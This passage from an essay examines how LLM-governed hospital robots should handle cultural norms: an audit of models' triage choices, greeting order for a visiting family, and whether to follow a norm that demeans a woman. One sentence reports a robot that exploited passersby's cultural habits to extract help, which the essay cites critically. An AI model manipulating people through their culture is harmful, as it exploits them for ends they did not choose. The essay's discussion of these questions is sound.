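None of the survey's samples was nationally representative, and on average 70 per cent of each society's participants were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students, its estimates hardly improved. All four models now have successors, which may be more accurate.

### Whom a robot helps first

Ignorance of local norms matters more when a robot has to choose between people. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (June 2026), Ng and Kasneci had four language models decide whom imaginary robots should help first. The choices were between many people and few, young and old, or high and low status. For instance, one robot had to give a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. They ran nine such stories in English for the United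 States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, with four kinds of prompt and 100 repetitions, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

They compared the results with the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people online decided whom a self-driving car should spare. On a scale from the weakest preference among 117 countries to the strongest, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00 for sparing the larger group. A model that reflected this difference would help the larger group more often in the American version than in the Japanese one.

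Four countries make six pairs, so a model that orders four pairs correctly and two incorrectly has a Kendall's tau of (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. A perfect score is 1, and 0 means that equal numbers of pairs are ordered correctly and incorrectly. Over all 864 pairs, the models scored 0.086. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315. In nearly half of the results on many versus few, the model did not distinguish between the countries.

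Telling the models which country they were in did not change the score on average, and asking them to reason step by step made it slightly negative. Adding examples of local tendencies raised the score to 0.319, but the researchers had written those examples to match the benchmark, so the prompt contained part of the answer. Even with the examples, the models did not improve at weighing many against few.

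It is doubtful that the benchmark applies to hospitals, because people who would spare a larger group from a car don't necessarily want a robot to tutor that group first, and the answers date from 2016 and 2017. The four models are also old. The differences between models are more worrying, and they don't depend on the benchmark. In the American stories about status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person 3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 90 per cent. A hospital that bought a robot running one of these models rather than the other would change its policy on homeless patients without anyone deciding to.

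### Greeting a family

Suppose a hospital robot brings Mr Hill his lunch while his wife, his grandson and his son-in-law's mother are visiting. Mrs Hill thinks the robot should greet her husband first, because it is his room. The son-in-law's mother, who is 84, comes from a family where everyone greets the eldest first. The grandson wants the robot to say hello and leave.

One approach is to use a default for each nationality. *A novel culture-dependent gesture selection system for a humanoid robot* (2014) describes a system that chooses a robot's greeting gesture by culture, and the hospital's robot could choose the order of greetings in the same way. This is quick and requires no input from the family. But the only nationality the hospital has on record is Mr Hill's, and the relatives visiting him don't share a custom.

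The robot could also ask whom to greet first. It would do better to ask Mr Hill beforehand, perhaps when he chooses his meals, because whoever it asks at the bedside will already have been greeted first.

Or it could start with a guess and learn from correction, though it would then have to offend someone first and work out why.

Some invented numbers show how the approaches compare. Ten families each receive five visits from the robot, and the national default is wrong for four of them:

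| Approach | Wrong greetings in 50 visits | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| National default | 20 | 0 |
| Learning, if the robot understands every correction | 4 | 0 |
| Learning, if it understands half of them | About 8 | 0 |
| Asking each family once | 0 | 10 |

Asking looks best if a question does less harm than a bad greeting. That is probably true for a patient who stays a week, but not for a visitor who passes the robot once in a corridor. The table also assumes that each family has one right answer, which the Hills do not. For them, "Good afternoon, everyone. I have Mr Hill's lunch" is better than greeting people in any order. It gives nobody precedence, fits the robot's errand, and gives the grandson what he wanted.

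A default is still useful as a first guess when the robot has to choose, for instance how far away to stop. The robot should drop the default at the first sign that it is wrong, and shouldn't apply what it learns from one visitor to everyone of the same nationality.

### When a local norm demeans someone

So far the aim has been to find out what people's norms are, but the fact that people follow a norm does not show that it is right. Suppose Mr Hill's brother tells the robot that staff in their family speak only to the men, so it should greet him and Mr Hill but neither greet nor answer Mrs Hill. Even if he is right about the custom and most families in the town follow it, that does not show that the robot should ignore Mrs Hill.

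One argument for conforming is that the robot's makers are outsiders. Evers, Maldonado and colleagues (2008), in *Relational vs. group self-construal*, observed that much of the design of autonomous systems took a Western view, and people elsewhere may reasonably resent a machine that follows foreign manners and corrects theirs. Outsiders also misread customs, and what looks to them like contempt may be a form of protection that the women themselves value. Conforming can have practical benefits too. People in Wang and colleagues' experiment were more willing to take advice from a robot that communicated in a culturally normal way, and a robot that conforms may be less likely to be sent away by the family, which could leave Mr Hill without his lunch.

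These are good reasons for humility about bows and distances, but they are weaker here because calling a norm "the town's custom" ignores a disagreement about who gets to speak for the town. A survey might find that most people follow the norm, but some of the women may follow it only because objecting would bring them trouble. Ng and Kasneci make a similar point about their own benchmark, which may reflect existing power structures rather than informed agreement. A robot's ability to influence people by following a norm doesn't justify following it either. *A Machiavellian robot in the wild, exploiting the culture of passersby* describes a robot that used people's culture to get more help from them, and a robot can do that for a bad purpose as easily as for a good one.

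Wide agreement on a norm doesn't justify building it into a robot. In the Moral Machine data, all 117 ranked countries leaned towards sparing people of higher status. A robot that followed this shared preference would tend to favour a chief executive over a homeless patient, and a hospital should still forbid that.

A robot could have a fixed minimum, a short list of things it does for everyone, wherever it works. It might answer anyone who speaks to it, call a nurse for anyone who needs one, and never rank patients by wealth, sex or religion. The main objection is that outsiders will probably write the list. They may also add their own etiquette, turning a rule against ignoring women into a rule that everyone must shake hands. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the list short, giving its reasons in public and letting local patients and staff challenge it. Some risk will remain, but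 without a list, whoever gives the robot its orders decides how it treats people.

Others would let users decide, because people know their own lives better than a manufacturer does and this avoids guessing from nationality. But the brother is also a user, and if the robot obeys the person who speaks up, it will obey the people the custom already favours. Users should be able to decide how the robot treats them, but not how it treats someone else. Mr Hill may ask it to call him "sir", and his brother may ask it not to speak to him at all, but neither can tell it to ignore Mrs Hill.

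The hard case is when Mrs Hill herself asks the robot to speak only to her husband. She may prefer it that way, or she may want to avoid an argument when she gets home. The robot can't tell which, and it would be presumptuous to overrule her by assuming she doesn't know her own mind. It should do as she asks in ordinary matters like greetings and lunch orders. It should still answer if she speaks to it, and fetch a nurse if she needs one. If staff want to know what she really prefers, one of them should ask her when the brother is out of the room.

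The three positions are more compatible than their defenders tend to allow. The hospital can set the minimum, each person can decide how the robot treats them within it, and local custom can supply the first guess when nobody has stated a preference. With the brother, the robot would say "Good afternoon, everyone", answer Mrs Hill when she asks about the soup, and not lecture him. A pointed greeting to Mrs Hill might please the designers, but she would have to deal with any consequences at home with the family.
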